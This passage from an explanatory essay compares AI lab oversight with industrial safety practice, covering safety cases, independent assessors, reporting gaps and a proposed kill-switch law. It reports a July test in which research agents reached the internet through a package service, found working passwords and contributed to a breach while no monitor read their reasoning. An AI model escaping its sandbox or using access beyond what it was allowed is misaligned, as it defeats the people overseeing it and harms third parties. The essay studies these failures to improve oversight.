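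One remedy is to make the company justify each exception in a written safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Raj reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

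Anyone writing a safety case for the July test would have had to argue that the agents could not reach the internet. Reviewers could not have known about undiscovered flaws in the package service, but they could have seen that it was the only thing separating the agents from the internet, that it was itself connected to the internet, and that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Safety cases are weak when the author and the approver want the same result. The review at Texas City also included an argument that the tower could not overfill, but that argument relied on instruments that nobody maintained.

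An argument approved at the start can also become outdated while the agent works. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says OpenAI relied on a single assessment made when the test began. He thinks each new capability the agent acquires should prompt another assessment. Plants reassess a safety system after every modification, but an agent's capabilities can change faster than a plant's equipment. The July agents found working passwords within days of reaching the internet.

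### Who checks the company

A plant's independent assessor can be a colleague of the designers, and OpenAI's regular checks are similar in this respect. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

After the July incident OpenAI went further and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models and that published their own report on how the agents had behaved. They were more independent than the plant standard requires assessors to be, but they were involved because OpenAI agreed to it. Their work also came after the harm, whereas a plant's assessor has to confirm that the safety system is ready before any petrol arrives.

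Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for information, whereas a plant has to give its assessors what they ask for. In August, 31 members of Congress asked for internal logs of the incident, and OpenAI did not hand them over, according to Digital Trends. A company can have good reasons to withhold logs that record working attack methods, but outsiders then have to rely largely on its account, as the public does for most of the figures here.

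The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that caused most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses severe risks under EU and Californian law, applies to models it has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A plant standard with a similar gap would not cover a refinery's pilot unit until the unit's products were on sale.

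The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in July, would require developers of especially powerful AI systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down after certain incidents. This requirement would have made less difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test but decided that they did not need to.
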